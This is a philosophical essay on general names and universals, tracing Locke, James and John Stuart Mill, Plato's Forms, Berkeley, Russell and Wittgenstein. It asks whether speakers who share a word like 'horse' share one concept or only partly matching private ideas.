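# General names, shared concepts and private ideas: what they imply for knowing another mind

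## What is at issue when people use the same general name?

A general name is a word that applies to each of many things. "Horse" is a general name, and so are "red", "gold" and "man". "Bucephalus" is not, since it belongs to one animal, the horse that Alexander the Great rode. Most words in any language are general, and philosophers have disputed since antiquity what such words stand for. Their disputes mix two questions. The first is what all horses share that lets one word apply to them all. The second is what all the people who say "horse" share, if anything, besides the sound. The answer to the second question limits how much anyone can learn about another person's mind from that person's words.

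Take two speakers, Anna and Ben. Anna grew up on a farm and knows how a horse smells when it comes in wet, how it shifts its weight before it kicks, and what it costs to feed through a winter. Ben has never stood next to one and knows horses from films, where he has mostly seen them from the side, galloping with a rider. Yet if they walked down a country road together, they would agree about which animals were horses. If Anna says there is a horse loose in the lane, Ben knows what to look out for. So something in Anna seems to match something in Ben, but it is harder than it sounds to say what.

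### Ideas, attributes and universals

The older texts call what Anna and Ben each have in mind an *idea*, meaning a content in one person's mind that no other person can inspect. A *complex idea* is one that a mind builds from simpler ideas by association or combination. Anna's idea of a horse presumably includes a shape, a size, a smell, warmth under the hand and a certain wariness. Ben's includes the same shape and roughly the same size, plus hoofbeats and a saddle. Philosophers who contrast concepts with ideas use *concept* to mean something that two people can both grasp, just as they can both know the same theorem.

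Another pair of terms comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher. The Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation* reprints the relevant section of his *A System of Logic*. A general name *denotes* the things it applies to and *connotes* the attributes for which it applies to them. "White" denotes snow, paper and the foam of the sea, and connotes whiteness. "Man" denotes Peter, Jane, John and everybody else, and connotes (Mill thought) having a body, animal life, reason and a certain outward form. Take away any of these and the name no longer applies. Swift's Houyhnhnms, in *Gulliver's Travels*, reason perfectly well, but they have the shape of horses, and Mill pointed out that nobody would call them men. A proper name such as "Paul" denotes somebody and connotes nothing. (The Logic Museum adds a warning against equating Mill's pair with the sense and reference of the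 German logician Gottlob Frege. For Frege a common noun refers to something abstract, and the individual horses are not its reference at all.)

According to the University of Washington summary *Mill*, Mill defines a general name as one that a speaker can truly affirm "in the same sense" of each of an indefinite number of things. This means that "horse" has the same sense when applied to each horse, but it doesn't guarantee that the word connotes the same thing for Ben as for Anna, even if it denotes the same animals for both.

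A *universal* is something supposed to be one and the same in many particular things, as redness is supposed to be in every red thing. There are three classical positions on universals.

Realists hold that universals exist outside the mind. On this view, Anna's old mare and the stallion in Ben's favourite western have something in common, and would have it even if nobody had ever thought about horses. Plato's theory of Forms is the best-known version of realism.

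Conceptualists hold that universals exist, but only in minds. In their view, the world outside the mind contains individual horses that are more or less alike, and the generality comes from how a mind groups them.

Nominalists deny that there are any universals. In their view, there are many horses and one word for them, and only the word is general. They must then explain why the word applies to these animals and not others, and they disagree about the explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists versions that appeal to predicates, to resemblance, and to "tropes", which are single instances of a property (the brownness of this mare, as distinct from the brownness of that one). It also classes conceptualism, like nominalism, as a form of anti-realism, so the three-way division is less clear than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) goes further and treats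 "the problem of universals" as a loose set of questions that has changed from period to period.

None of the three positions settles whether Anna and Ben have the same idea of a horse. If realism is true, every horse contains the same horse-nature, but Anna and Ben could still have different ideas of it, as two visitors can have different impressions of one town. If nominalism is true, they share the word, but it remains open whether anything in their minds also matches. Conceptualism, if anything, makes the question more pressing, because it holds that universals exist only in minds. If Anna and Ben each have their own, there are as many horse-universals as there are people who know the word.

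### Locke: every word stands for the speaker's own idea

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke started from the claim that a person's thoughts are all "within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others". People who want each other's company therefore need outward signs of their thoughts, and sounds serve well because they are quick and plentiful. Speakers choose which sounds stand for which ideas. If the connection were natural, all mankind would speak one language. Locke concluded that a word directly signifies "nothing but the ideas in the mind of him that uses" it.

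His argument for the "nothing but" is roughly that making a word the sign of something is a voluntary act, and nobody can do it for a thing he has no idea of. The word would then be a sign of something unknown to him, and so of nothing. The same holds for another man's idea, since a speaker can only represent it to himself by some idea of his own. So even someone who resolves to use a word exactly as his neighbours do is still attaching it to his own idea of what they mean.

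Locke uses gold as an example. A child who has noticed only the metal's bright shining yellow applies "gold" to that colour alone, and therefore also calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. A closer observer adds great weight, and for him the word stands for a complex idea of something yellow and very heavy. A third person adds fusibility, the capacity to melt, and a fourth adds that gold bends under the hammer without breaking. All four say "gold", but on Locke's account each can apply it only to the idea he has.

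The child reveals that his idea is different when he applies the word to a peacock's tail. The others might never reveal their differences. If every heavy, shining yellow thing they encounter also happens to melt, then the man whose idea includes melting and the man whose idea does not will agree about every ring and coin, possibly for life. Anna and Ben are in the same situation. People with different ideas can apply a word to the same objects as long as the relevant features occur together, and they will disagree only over an odd case, such as a peacock's tail, a zebra, or a convincing mechanical horse on a film set.

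Locke also had an explanation for why such differences should be common. He thought the mind forms general ideas by leaving out parts of particular ones, without adding anything new. A child starts with ideas of its nurse and its mother, each representing only that person. When it notices that many other creatures resemble them, it leaves out whatever is peculiar to Peter or James or Mary or Jane and keeps the rest under the name "man". The idea of a horse is likewise the idea of Bucephalus, or of whatever horses one has met, without what was special to each. Leaving out still more gives the idea of an animal. But if everyone starts from different examples, there is no reason to expect the resulting ideas to match, and Locke said outright that complex ideas "are often, in several men, different collections of simple ideas". People differ, for instance, over what counts as covetousness. Even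 the idea of "man" was unsettled. People had disputed whether a particular newborn was human, and whether to feed and baptise it, which Locke thought they could not have done if nature had fixed the idea for them.

This places Locke nearest to the conceptualists. He wrote that generality and universality are "the inventions and creatures of the understanding", and that everything that exists is particular, including words and ideas. But he did not think the sorting was arbitrary, because nature makes many things alike, especially animals, and this likeness guides the mind.

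Locke observed that people, in their thoughts, give their words a "secret reference" to two things besides their own ideas. They suppose that a word also marks the idea in the hearer's mind, since otherwise they would be talking in vain, as if speaking two different languages. They also suppose that it stands for things as they really are, because nobody wants to be describing only his own imagination. Locke thought the second supposition an abuse of words. He was milder about the first, noting that people do not usually check whether their ideas agree with their hearers' and think it enough to use the word in what they take to be its common meaning.

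If he was right, this explains why a shared meaning can seem too obvious to need proof. Everyone who talks assumes it, hardly anyone tests it, and cases like the peacock seldom come up in ordinary life.

However, the argument does not show that "horse" stands for an idea, even if nobody can use the word meaningfully without having some idea of a horse. Anna cannot see a horse without eyes, but she sees the horse, not her eyes. Mill's usage avoids this mistake, since on his account "horse" denotes the animals themselves. The gold example survives the objection because it needs no theory of signification. Whatever "gold" stands for, the child and the metalworker have different things in mind when they say it.

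Locke's standard for being understood also causes him trouble. He wrote that a man does not speak intelligibly unless his words excite in the hearer the same ideas he makes them stand for. But he also held that words often fail to do this, and that nobody has the power to make them. He noted that the emperor Augustus admitted he could not make a new Latin word, and took this to mean that even an emperor could not decide what idea a sound would stand for in his subjects' mouths. Together, these claims imply that much successful conversation is unintelligible. A child who asks to see the gold ring gets to see it, even if her idea of gold differs from the listener's. So either understanding does not require the same ideas, or "the same" in Locke's requirement must mean something looser than exactly alike.

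### What "the same" can mean

In *On Sameness and Identity* (1890), the American philosopher George Stuart Fullerton blamed a great many philosophical quarrels on the word "same" and sorted its uses into seven kinds. First, a pain is the same as itself at any given instant. Second, yesterday's pain and today's are the same if they are alike. Third, a man who sees a small bluish patch across a field, and a large green one from nearer the next day, says he has seen the same tree. The two views need not be alike, because they belong to one series, the life history of one object. Fourth, a botanist calls two plants the same because they belong to one class, without meaning that they are one plant. Fifth, a memory or a mirror reflection is treated as the same as the thing it represents. Sixth, two people see the same object. Seventh, people who believe in a real tree behind the tree as seen talk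 about both as if they were one.

Fullerton thought the long dispute over universals showed how easily people confuse these uses. People readily accept that the red someone imagined yesterday and the red he imagines today are two similar events, but with something like triangularity they are tempted to say that one identical item occurred on both days. Fullerton saw no reason to treat the two cases differently. He extended the point across minds, holding that a sensation in one person may be "the same" as a sensation in another, provided we remember that there are two.

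Fullerton's account of two people seeing the same thing matters most for Anna and Ben. He argued that when a man says he and another person see one cherry tree, he has in mind the tree, the other person's body in a certain relation to it, and the thought of a perception belonging to that body, which he supplies by analogy with his own case. The two perceptions need not be alike. A colour-blind man who knows he is colour-blind does not suppose that others see the ripe fruit as he does, but he still says, correctly, that he and they see the same tree.

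For "Anna and Ben mean the same by 'horse'", there are then at least four claims to keep apart:

1. They pick out the same objects. In Mill's terms, the word denotes the same things for both.
2. They grasp numerically one concept, so that there is a single thing to which both minds stand in some relation, as two people may look at a single tree.
3. They have exactly similar private ideas, which are two things that do not differ in kind, like two coins from one die.
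4. They have partly similar private ideas, alike in some components and unlike in others.

Only the claim about objects can be checked directly, and Anna and Ben have checked it only for the horses they have met. The other claims are rival explanations of their agreement. They might agree because they share one concept, because they have two exactly similar ideas, or because their ideas differ a good deal but they recognize horses by features that happen to go together in real horses.

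The claim that two people share one concept is most easily confused with the claim that they have exactly similar ideas, because their conversation would look the same in either case. If Anna died, her idea of a horse would cease to exist and Ben's would remain, however perfectly the two had matched, just as melting one coin leaves an identical coin intact. A concept they had both grasped would be unaffected, except that one fewer person would grasp it. Fullerton's analysis also raises a difficulty for the claim of one concept. We have grounds for saying that two people see the same cherry tree because the tree is a public object and both their bodies are in front of it. Nobody can stand in front of a concept, so the grounds for saying that two people share one would have to come from somewhere else.

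### The two views

On the *shared-concept view*, a general name expresses one concept that is independent of any single mind and that all competent users grasp. Anna's stable smells and Ben's cavalry charges then only accompany the meaning, and either person could lose these associations and still understand the word. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what sort of thing the concept is and how separate minds can all grasp it.

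On the *overlap view*, a general name is backed only by its users' private ideas, which partly match. There is no meaning of "horse" beyond Anna's idea, Ben's idea, everyone else's, and the habits of correction that keep these ideas from becoming too different. In the limiting case, the ideas match exactly. It is difficult to say how much overlap is enough, and how two people with different ideas can contradict each other instead of talking about different things.

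Whether people share one concept or have separate ideas that overlap changes what it would take to know another mind. If there is one shared concept, Anna can learn what Ben is thinking, when he thinks that a horse is in the lane, by finding out whether he has grasped that concept. His use of the word is good evidence that he has, since he applies it to the right animals, withholds it from cows, and expects the thing to eat grass and perhaps to bolt. Once she is satisfied that he has grasped it, she knows the content of his thought, because it is also the content of hers. On the overlap view, the same evidence shows only that his idea is close enough to hers for them to apply the word to the same animals. It leaves open how far the rest matches, and where. She would have to estimate the likeness component by component, without being able to compare the two ideas directly. For some components,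 such as how the brown of a bay coat looks to him (Locke himself considered that colours might look different to different people), it is not obvious that anything Ben could say or do would settle the matter.

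## Why does a general name seem to stand for one thing?

Anna and Ben use one word for a great many animals, so the word may seem to stand for one thing. Plato's classic argument for that conclusion is about horses and beds, but it also has consequences for speakers. If "horse" stands for a single thing outside both their minds, then Anna and Ben can both grasp it, and the shared-concept view has the object it needs. James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, thought there was no such object and tried to explain how philosophers had come to believe in one.

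### From one name to one Form

Plato, in *The Republic*, has Socrates begin an inquiry in what he calls the usual manner, by assuming one Form wherever a number of individuals have a common name. The world contains plenty of beds and tables, but there are only two Forms of them, one of the bed and one of the table. A carpenter makes this or that bed in accordance with the Form, and no carpenter makes the Form itself. (Older translations call Forms "ideas", which is confusing, because a Form in Plato's sense is not a content of anybody's mind.)

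Aristotle called this reasoning the One over Many. Cohen (1999), in *The "One Over Many" Argument*, reconstructs it with a single premise, that certain things are all tables. The conclusion is that there is a Form they all share in, and that sharing in it makes them tables. The last part comes from another dialogue, the *Phaedo*, where Socrates holds that beautiful things are beautiful only because they share in Beauty, but declines to say exactly what the sharing consists in. The Form is therefore supposed to explain why each of these objects is a table, which a mere label for the group would not do.

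The inference is incomplete as it stands, because the fact that several things are tables does not by itself imply that some further thing exists. In *The One over Many*, Fine (1980) translates a fuller version from the ancient commentator Alexander, which partly fills this gap. Each of the many men is a man, but what we predicate of them all cannot be the same as any one of them, because if to be a man were to be Peter, Jane could not be one. The conclusion is that there must be something besides the particular men, and separate from them. Aristotle objected that this does not prove separate Forms, and he seems to be right. Two cups can have the same shape, and that shape is not the same thing as either cup, but we don't expect to find it apart from them.

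Plato also gives a very short argument that there is only one Form of the bed. If there were two, a third would appear whose character they both had, and that third one would be the real Form. The philosopher Anna Marmodoro examines this as the Third Bed Argument.

Scholars disagree about how to read the sentence on common names. On the traditional reading, every group of things with a common name has a Form. In 1917 J. A. Smith proposed a weaker reading of the Greek, that each Form is unique and goes with a plurality of things that have its name. On Smith's reading, some general names might have no Form behind them, so the word "horse" would not be enough to show that there is a Form of Horse.

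### The objections in the *Parmenides*

Plato himself raised a problem for the theory in his *Parmenides* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), where Parmenides questions a young Socrates who believes in Forms. Socrates looks at many great things, sees one character in them all, and concludes that greatness is one. Parmenides asks whether, if Socrates looks at greatness and the great things together, a further greatness will appear that makes all of them great. If so, another will appear beyond that, and Socrates will have infinitely many Forms of greatness instead of one.

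This objection uses Plato's own Third Bed Argument against him. If two Forms of the bed need a third because they have something in common, then a Form and the things under it seem to need another for the same reason. The regress depends on two assumptions that Parmenides leaves unstated: that greatness is itself great, and that whatever makes the members of a group great must lie outside the group. A Platonist could deny that greatness is great, just as one might say that the Form of Horse is not a horse. But this is awkward if Forms are perfect examples of the qualities they explain, as Cohen takes them to be in the *Phaedo* and the *Republic*, because a perfect example of a table is presumably a table.

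Socrates then suggests that each Form may be only a thought, which exists nowhere but in minds, so that each could be one without any regress. Helmig (2007), in *Plato's Arguments Against Conceptualism*, notes that readers commonly identify this suggestion with conceptualism. Parmenides replies first that a thought must be of something that is. If it is a thought of one element that belongs to all the things in question, then that element is the Form, and the thought is merely about it. Second, if other things partake of Forms, and Forms are thoughts, then either everything consists of thoughts and all things think, or there are thoughts that do not think. Socrates finds this unreasonable and drops the suggestion.

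The reply about things that think is weaker, because a conceptualist need only hold that minds group horses together, not that horses have bits of thought in them. It has more force if Sedley (2024), in *Are Platonic Forms Concepts?*, is right that the "thoughts" in this passage are acts of thinking rather than their contents, since a horse can hardly be a horse by partaking of somebody's act of thinking. The reply about what a thought is *of* is harder to answer, but here Parmenides assumes that a thought about all horses must have one thing as its object. Such a thought could instead be of many horses at once, or of one after another, and James Mill's theory is an attempt to show how.

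In Plato's *Parmenides*, Socrates' last suggestion is that Forms are patterns in nature and that things partake of them by resembling them. Parmenides answers that resemblance goes both ways. If a horse is like the Form, the Form is like the horse, and on Socrates' own theory two things are alike because they partake of the same Form. So there must be a further Form that makes the horse and the original Form alike, and then another. Yet Parmenides does not tell Socrates to give up the theory. After listing its difficulties, he turns to the predicament of anyone who rejects Forms because of them. The historian George Grote summarized the conclusion as being that the theory has to stay because general reasoning would be impossible without it. This argument differs from the One over Many because it concerns what thinking requires, and its conclusion would not follow merely because a word applies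 to many things.

### James Mill's explanation of the mistake

Chapter VIII of James Mill's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind* (1829) begins its positive account with a shortage of words. People first meet individuals, and name individuals. But nobody could remember a name for every individual, or get through them all in conversation, so one name has to serve for many. Mill claimed that people form classes solely for this reason. (His son, who edited the book in 1869, disagreed. With only the names of individuals, John Stuart Mill pointed out, we could assert nothing about them except that one is not another.)

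On this theory, words get their meaning by association. People hear "St Paul's" so often while thinking of a certain building that the name and the idea of the building come to call each other up. Suppose a child learns "foot" as the name of one of its feet. At first the word calls up only that foot. Then the child hears the word used for its other foot. Now the word suggests one foot, the idea of that foot suggests the word again, and the word suggests the other foot. With practice, this happens too fast to notice.

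The same thing happens on a larger scale with "man" or "horse". Anna may have first used "horse" for her father's mare, then for the pony next door, the horses at the fair, and eventually horses she has only imagined. The name can now call up any of them, and it calls up a great many in such quick succession that they run together into one complex idea. Mill thought nobody could doubt this last step, because we combine ideas this way all the time. The idea of an army is made up of the ideas of many soldiers, and the idea of a forest is made up of the ideas of many trees.

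An idea with that many parts is bound to be indistinct. Mill's example is a figure with a thousand sides. The number is precise, and one can calculate with it, but nobody can tell from the idea whether the figure has a thousand sides or a thousand and one. Likewise, the idea that goes with the word "man" is single because its parts have fused, and blurred because there are so many of them. Mill thought this blurring was the main reason philosophers found general names mysterious. He held that the word had a very complicated idea, whereas realists had supposed that its idea was simple and nominalists, he said, that it had none.

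Mill then described how philosophers came to treat this blur as a real thing. They said that the mind forms a class by ignoring how individuals differ and attending to what they have in common. Mill objected that "Every colour is an individual colour", and likewise every size and shape, so one horse's brown is not another's and there is nothing common to attend to. Philosophers who insisted that there was something more couldn't say what it was, so they named it and then took it for an object before the mind. They went on to take it for something outside the mind, an essence or eternal pattern, which they thought a worthier object of science than mortal animals because it never changes. Mill quoted two of his predecessors at length to show how far this could go. James Harris had written of objects that exist whole in each member of an infinite multitude, and Ralph Cudworth had maintained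 that the essences of triangles and circles would still exist if every geometrician in the world were dead.

Mill had more respect for Plato himself. He thought Plato's phrase about seeing the One in the Many, and the Many in the One, was a striking description of what happens in classification. The Many are the individuals, and the One is the aggregate grouped under the name. In Mill's view, Plato's error was to take the One "not for the aggregate, but something pervading the aggregate".

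Mill's account fits the overlap view well. Anna's complex idea is an aggregate of the horses in her life and Ben's is an aggregate of the horses in his films, so we have no reason to expect the two ideas to be the same. But Anna and Ben each have one word and one idea that feels like a unit and is too vague to show what went into it. They could easily mistake this for sharing a single thing.

Mill's own comparisons with an army and a forest raise a problem, however. Those ideas are just as complex and indistinct as the idea of a man, but nobody thinks that an army exists whole in every soldier. Indistinctness therefore cannot produce the belief in a One that is wholly present in each of the Many. The difference must be that, as Mill also noticed, "man" names each man as well as the whole combination, whereas "army" does not name each soldier. This leads people to look for something in each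 man that would justify the name, and they are not obviously confused to do so.

It is also doubtful that many people ever had the illusion. Bertrand Russell, the English philosopher, remarked in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that hardly anyone but students of philosophy ever realizes that universals exist. When we hear that Charles I's head was cut off, we think of Charles and his head, and do not dwell on what "head" or "cut" means in general. If association made people believe in universals, one would expect farmers and children to believe in them too. Most people seem to have something closer to what Locke described, an unexamined assumption that others mean the same things by their words as they do.

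### Grote's notes

The edition of 1869 carries long notes by Grote, who admired the chapter but thought it got Plato wrong. Grote pointed out that in the *Timaeus*, the *Phaedo*, the *Symposium* and the *Republic*, the Form exists apart from the particulars and does not pervade them. In the simile of the cave, the student of philosophy must turn away from particular things to see the Forms. The idea of a One that pervades the Many is closer to the view Aristotle held against Plato. Grote suspected that Mill had been following Cudworth, who claimed that Plato's Forms exist only in minds. Cudworth cited as proof the passage of the *Parmenides* in which Socrates makes that suggestion and then gives it up. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed Plato's name for the conjecture that neural networks converge on one representation of the world.

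This corrects the history, but Mill's theory could still hold. If it was a mistake to think that the One was something in the particulars, it was presumably a bigger mistake to think that it was something outside them.

Grote's other, more fundamental objection was to Mill's explanation, in his next chapter, on abstraction, of how "black" becomes general. According to Mill, we say "black man", and soon see that "for the same reason" we may say "black horse" and "black coat". Grote argued that this reason can only be that the horse has the same colour as the man. He accepted that the shades may differ and that a class-name leaves out such differences, but denied that each object's colour is an individual in the way that the object is. He held that a quality of one thing may belong to any number of others, and that without a common quality, it would be incorrect to give two things the same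 name.

Grote shows that association is not enough to explain a general name, but he does not show that there is one blackness. By Fullerton's distinctions, two people can be in bed "for the same reason" if each has a fever, even though there are two fevers. Mill could likewise say that the black of the horse is exactly similar to the black of the coat, and that he needs no other kind of sameness. His son took this line in a note, where he said that the impressions different objects make on us are the same only in the sense of being exactly similar. Association is not enough because Anna associates "horse" with many things that are not horses, such as saddles, hay and her father, yet she does not call the hay a horse. Mill knew that he needed something else to determine which associated things get the name. His answer was resemblance, which he proposed to treat as an idea "familiar and sufficiently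 understood", leaving its analysis for later.

Grote also asked whether this sort of classification is any good. Socrates used to ask Athenians what courage was, or justice, or a city. They had learnt the words in the way Mill describes and were surprised to be asked, but within a few questions they were contradicting themselves. Plato concluded that classes people pick up merely by learning to talk are worse than ignorance, because they come with a false conviction of knowledge. He wanted to break them up and sort things again. This fits poorly with the assumption of a Form behind every common name, and better with the weaker reading of that sentence. It also means that Plato cannot have regarded fluent use of a word as evidence that the speaker had grasped the Form.

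### Does explaining a belief refute it?

Suppose Anna believes there is a horse in the lane because she hears what sounds like hooves, and then finds Ben behind the hedge, knocking two halves of a coconut together. She has lost her reason for believing in the horse, but she hasn't learned that there is no horse. If she now sees droppings on the road, she may have to believe in it again.

If Mill's explanation works, it works in a similar way. A mind that formed associations as he describes would come to feel that "horse" stood for one thing whether or not a universal existed, so the feeling is not evidence for the universal. But a realist could accept the whole story about the child's feet and still believe in universals, because the story is also what we would expect if they existed. Mill also says that the medieval Church preached realism as orthodoxy and hunted down the nominalists and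 their books. That might explain why realism won the argument, but it doesn't show whether realism is true.

Explaining why people hold this belief doesn't show that it is false, or even that we should stop holding it. The critic also has to answer any other reasons for it. Plato's reason was that something must explain why many different things are all beds, and that a Form would explain it. The critic therefore needs another explanation of the same fact, one that doesn't rely on a universal of its own. Mill offers one, so he does more than explain where the belief came from. He holds that every colour is an individual colour, and that we use one name for many of them because they resemble each other. His explanation then depends on whether resemblance can play this role without becoming another One over Many.

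### Is resemblance itself a universal?

Russell argued that resemblance cannot replace universals. Suppose we try to avoid the universal whiteness by picking a particular white patch and calling a thing white if it resembles that patch in the right way. The same resemblance must then hold between many pairs of white things, which makes it a universal. We might instead say that every pair has its own resemblance, so that the likeness between snow and the patch is different from the likeness between paper and the patch. But these likenesses resemble each other, and we have to ask whether that resemblance is one or many. Russell thought we would eventually have to admit resemblance as a true universal, after which it would no longer be worth inventing implausible theories to avoid the others.

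The last step is advice about economy. Russell himself conceded that nobody can strictly prove that there are qualities such as whiteness, only that there are relations. A nominalist could therefore accept resemblance as the only universal. That would be an odd sort of nominalism, but it would still not include a Form of Horse.

Most nominalists want to concede nothing. Resemblance nominalism, as Rodriguez-Pereyra (2004) defines it in *Paradigms and Russell's Resemblance Regress*, denies that there are universals or tropes and holds that white things are white because of their resemblances. Its main defence is that things can resemble each other without any extra thing existing. Armstrong, in *Universals*, classes resemblance as an internal relation, which means that the natures of the two things settle whether it holds. Anna's mare is taller than the pony next door, and their heights alone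 are enough to make this true. In the same way, snow and paper are alike simply because of how each of them is. One can add that this likeness is like the likeness between snow and foam, and so on for ever, but these are only more truths about the same white things.

An infinite series is damaging only if each step depends on the next. If it is true that it is raining, then it is true that this is true, and so on without end, but this series is harmless because no step depends on a later one. A nominalist's series is also harmless if she says that snow and paper are alike because of how each of them is, but it is damaging if she says they are alike because their likeness resembles other likenesses.

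The realist will ask what "how each of them is" can mean, if not that snow is white and paper is white. To the realist this looks circular, because the whiteness then explains the resemblance, and the nominalist had promised to explain the whiteness by the resemblance. This is the best reply available, and a nominalist can only answer that explanation has to stop somewhere and may as well stop at things being alike. But the realist leaves one relation unexplained too, the relation between a thing and its Form. Socrates never said what it is for a bed to share in the Form of the bed, and when he tried to explain it as resemblance, Parmenides produced a regress of likenesses very much like Russell's.

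The regress exposes a gap in James Mill's account, but it does not prove that there is a universal behind "horse". His account requires resemblance to be a plain fact about individuals, and he assumed this when he should have argued for it.

Russell also changed his mind about how we know universals. In 1912 he thought we are directly acquainted with whiteness, which we learn to abstract from the white patches we see. Later, in *The Analysis of Mind*, he held that universals are part of the structure of the world but that we infer them rather than find them among our data. Robles (1978) quotes this position and largely shares it. On Russell's later view, a realist can agree with Mill that the feeling of oneness is no evidence for universals and still believe in them for other reasons.

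### Wittgenstein on the craving for generality

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein also thought it was a mistake to search for one thing behind a general name. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s, he attributed the search to a "craving for generality" that had several sources. People assume that all the things under one name must have something in common, though he thought that games, for example, have only overlapping likenesses, as members of a family do. People also think of a property as an ingredient, as if beauty were in beautiful things the way alcohol is in beer and wine, and could in principle be distilled. And they admire science, which explains many phenomena by a few laws, and expect philosophy to do the same.

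Another of his sources bears directly on Mill. Wittgenstein said we are inclined to think that someone who has learnt the word "leaf" has acquired a kind of general picture of a leaf, containing only what all leaves have in common. He compared this picture to Francis Galton's composite photographs, made by printing several faces on top of one another. He traced the inclination to the idea that every word works like a proper name, and so must name some object, or at least some image. Cohen's account of Plato fits this diagnosis closely, since he takes Plato to have treated general terms as proper names of Forms, with ordinary beds and tables bearing those names by courtesy.

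Mill's complex idea is not quite a composite photograph, because it still contains the individuals, though blurred. But he shared the assumption that a word must call up something in the mind to mean anything. Wittgenstein argues that an image may come when we understand a word, but understanding does not require it. Nobody would say that a person told to imagine a yellow patch must first imagine one to understand the order, and then imagine another to match it. Likewise, a person told to take a yellow ball out of a bag need not imagine something yellow before looking for the ball. If this is right, Mill was wrong about why a general name seems to stand for one thing, because people could use "horse" perfectly well without a blurred crowd of horses in their heads and still be tempted to ask what the word stands for.

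When Wittgenstein talks of a craving, he is explaining where a belief comes from, as Mill did, and his explanation proves no more than Mill's. His case has to rest on the examples. They are persuasive for "game", but less so for "triangle", because it is easy to say what all triangles have in common.

### The same argument across minds

Another of Russell's arguments applies directly to Anna and Ben. He wrote that universals cannot be thoughts, because each act of thinking is a separate event that belongs to one person at one time. If whiteness were a thought, no two people could think of it, and nobody could think of it twice. Whiteness must therefore be what these acts of thinking are about. Frege placed objects of this kind in a separate realm, neither physical nor mental.

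This is the same as Parmenides' reply to Socrates. It is also the One over Many argument, applied to thoughts instead of beds: there are many thoughts of whiteness, so there must be one whiteness that they are all thoughts of. Anyone who resisted the step from many beds to one Form can resist this step for the same reason. Two thoughts may be "of the same colour" because they are alike in the right way, without there being a third thing that both are about.

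Even if Russell is right that each of them has a universal to think of, they have to be thinking of the same one. Anna may be thinking of one that covers every horse, and Ben of one that covers only animals fit to ride. As with Locke's gold, only an odd case such as a foal would reveal the difference. If there are no universals, the only question left is how closely Anna's thought resembles Ben's, which is a matter of degree.

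## Can partly matching ideas give a name a common meaning?

If there is no universal for Anna and Ben both to think of, they have only their own ideas, which partly match. That could still give "horse" a common meaning, as long as their ideas match in the part that determines the word's meaning. Locke's theory of general ideas implies an answer about which part that is, but it has difficulty with the general idea of a triangle.

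### Locke's triangle and Berkeley's line

On Locke's account, a mind forms a general idea by leaving out whatever differs between the particular ones. This seems harder for triangles than for horses, because triangles differ in their angles and in the relative lengths of their sides, and a figure with no particular angles or sides is hardly a triangle. Locke accepted the consequence and wrote that the general idea of a triangle is neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He was giving an example of how much effort general ideas take to form, and he admitted that such a thing is imperfect and could not exist. If Anna and Ben could each form this idea, it would make an excellent common meaning, because it would lack every feature on which their experiences of triangles might differ.

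The Irish philosopher George Berkeley quoted the passage in the introduction to his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He asked his readers to search their own thoughts for an idea that fitted the description and said he would not argue with anyone who found one, though he plainly expected that nobody would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley (1685—1753)*, he considered Locke's account of abstraction the best, and he blamed abstract ideas for all philosophical perplexity.

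Berkeley held that every idea is particular, and that a particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of the same sort. To show how to cut a line in half, a geometer might draw a black line an inch long. This line stands for all lines, whatever their length or colour, so what he shows of it holds for the others. Similarly, a proof about triangles may use a figure with a right angle and two equal sides, but it also applies to triangles without these features if they are not mentioned in the proof. Berkeley later added that we can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles.

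*Berkeley and Proof in Geometry* (2012) raises a problem for this by arguing that, given Berkeley's view of extension, there are no Euclidean triangles for anybody to attend to. The geometer has to treat the diagram as if it obeyed Euclid's constraints, and this convention is what makes the proof general. On this reading, even the simplest case depends on both the figure and an agreed way of treating it.

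On Berkeley's account, Anna's and Ben's ideas need not look alike. When they hear "triangle", Ben can picture a road sign and Anna the gable of a barn, and both ideas can still stand for all triangles. But an idea doesn't determine by itself what it stands for. Ben's road sign could stand for all triangles, for equilateral ones only, or for every figure with straight sides. Saying that it stands for others "of the same sort" helps only if something has already fixed the sort. In geometry we can check which features the proof used, but when Ben thinks of a horse, there is usually no proof to check.

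### Mill's nucleus

John Stuart Mill gave his answer in a long note to his father's book. He doubted that anyone's idea of a man contained all the individuals his father had put into it. Someone who has known many men doesn't recall them all whenever he hears the word. He may picture one man, or several in turn, and different ones the next day.

Mill thought that some classes form on their own because people think of like things together, but that these classes rest on obvious, superficial likenesses. Other likenesses matter more to us and are harder to see, because they lie in how things act on one another. To group things by these, we give them a common name and associate it especially strongly with the features we care about. The name will also bring other features to mind, because we can't imagine a horse with only the features common to all horses. Mill agreed with Berkeley about this.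 We picture a triangle sometimes in one form and sometimes in another, knowing that the other forms would do as well.

The extra features vary from person to person. Mill wrote that the images the word "horse" calls up depend on accidents such as a person's taste in horses, the horses he owns, the descriptions he last read, and the peculiarities of the horses he has recently seen. So Anna pictures a wet mare and Ben a cavalry charge. But each complex idea has what Mill called an "inner nucleus of definite elements always the same", among a much larger number of elements that vary without limit.

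Mill concluded from this that the meaning of a general name is only the nucleus of the complex idea that goes with it. The rest of the idea is never exactly the same in any two people, and it is not what lets them use the name in the same way or convey the same thoughts. He allowed that some people's ideas are very meagre and others' very ample. Someone who knows a kind of animal only from a definition in a scientific book will still imagine it with some appearance, perhaps one that no such animal ever had. That person can use the name correctly because they will apply it to whatever has the defining attributes and expect those attributes in whatever others apply it to.

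Mill thought this explained why earlier philosophers had wrongly supposed that a general idea contains only its nucleus. They had made this mistake because a general idea functions only through its nucleus. In the terms of his *Logic*, the nucleus in a speaker's mind consists of the speaker's ideas of the attributes that the name connotes.

This is an attractive compromise between the shared-concept view and the overlap view. It allows Anna and Ben to mean the same thing even if their ideas differ in most respects. It is also more specific than the claim that their ideas overlap, since it requires certain features to match and allows the rest to differ.

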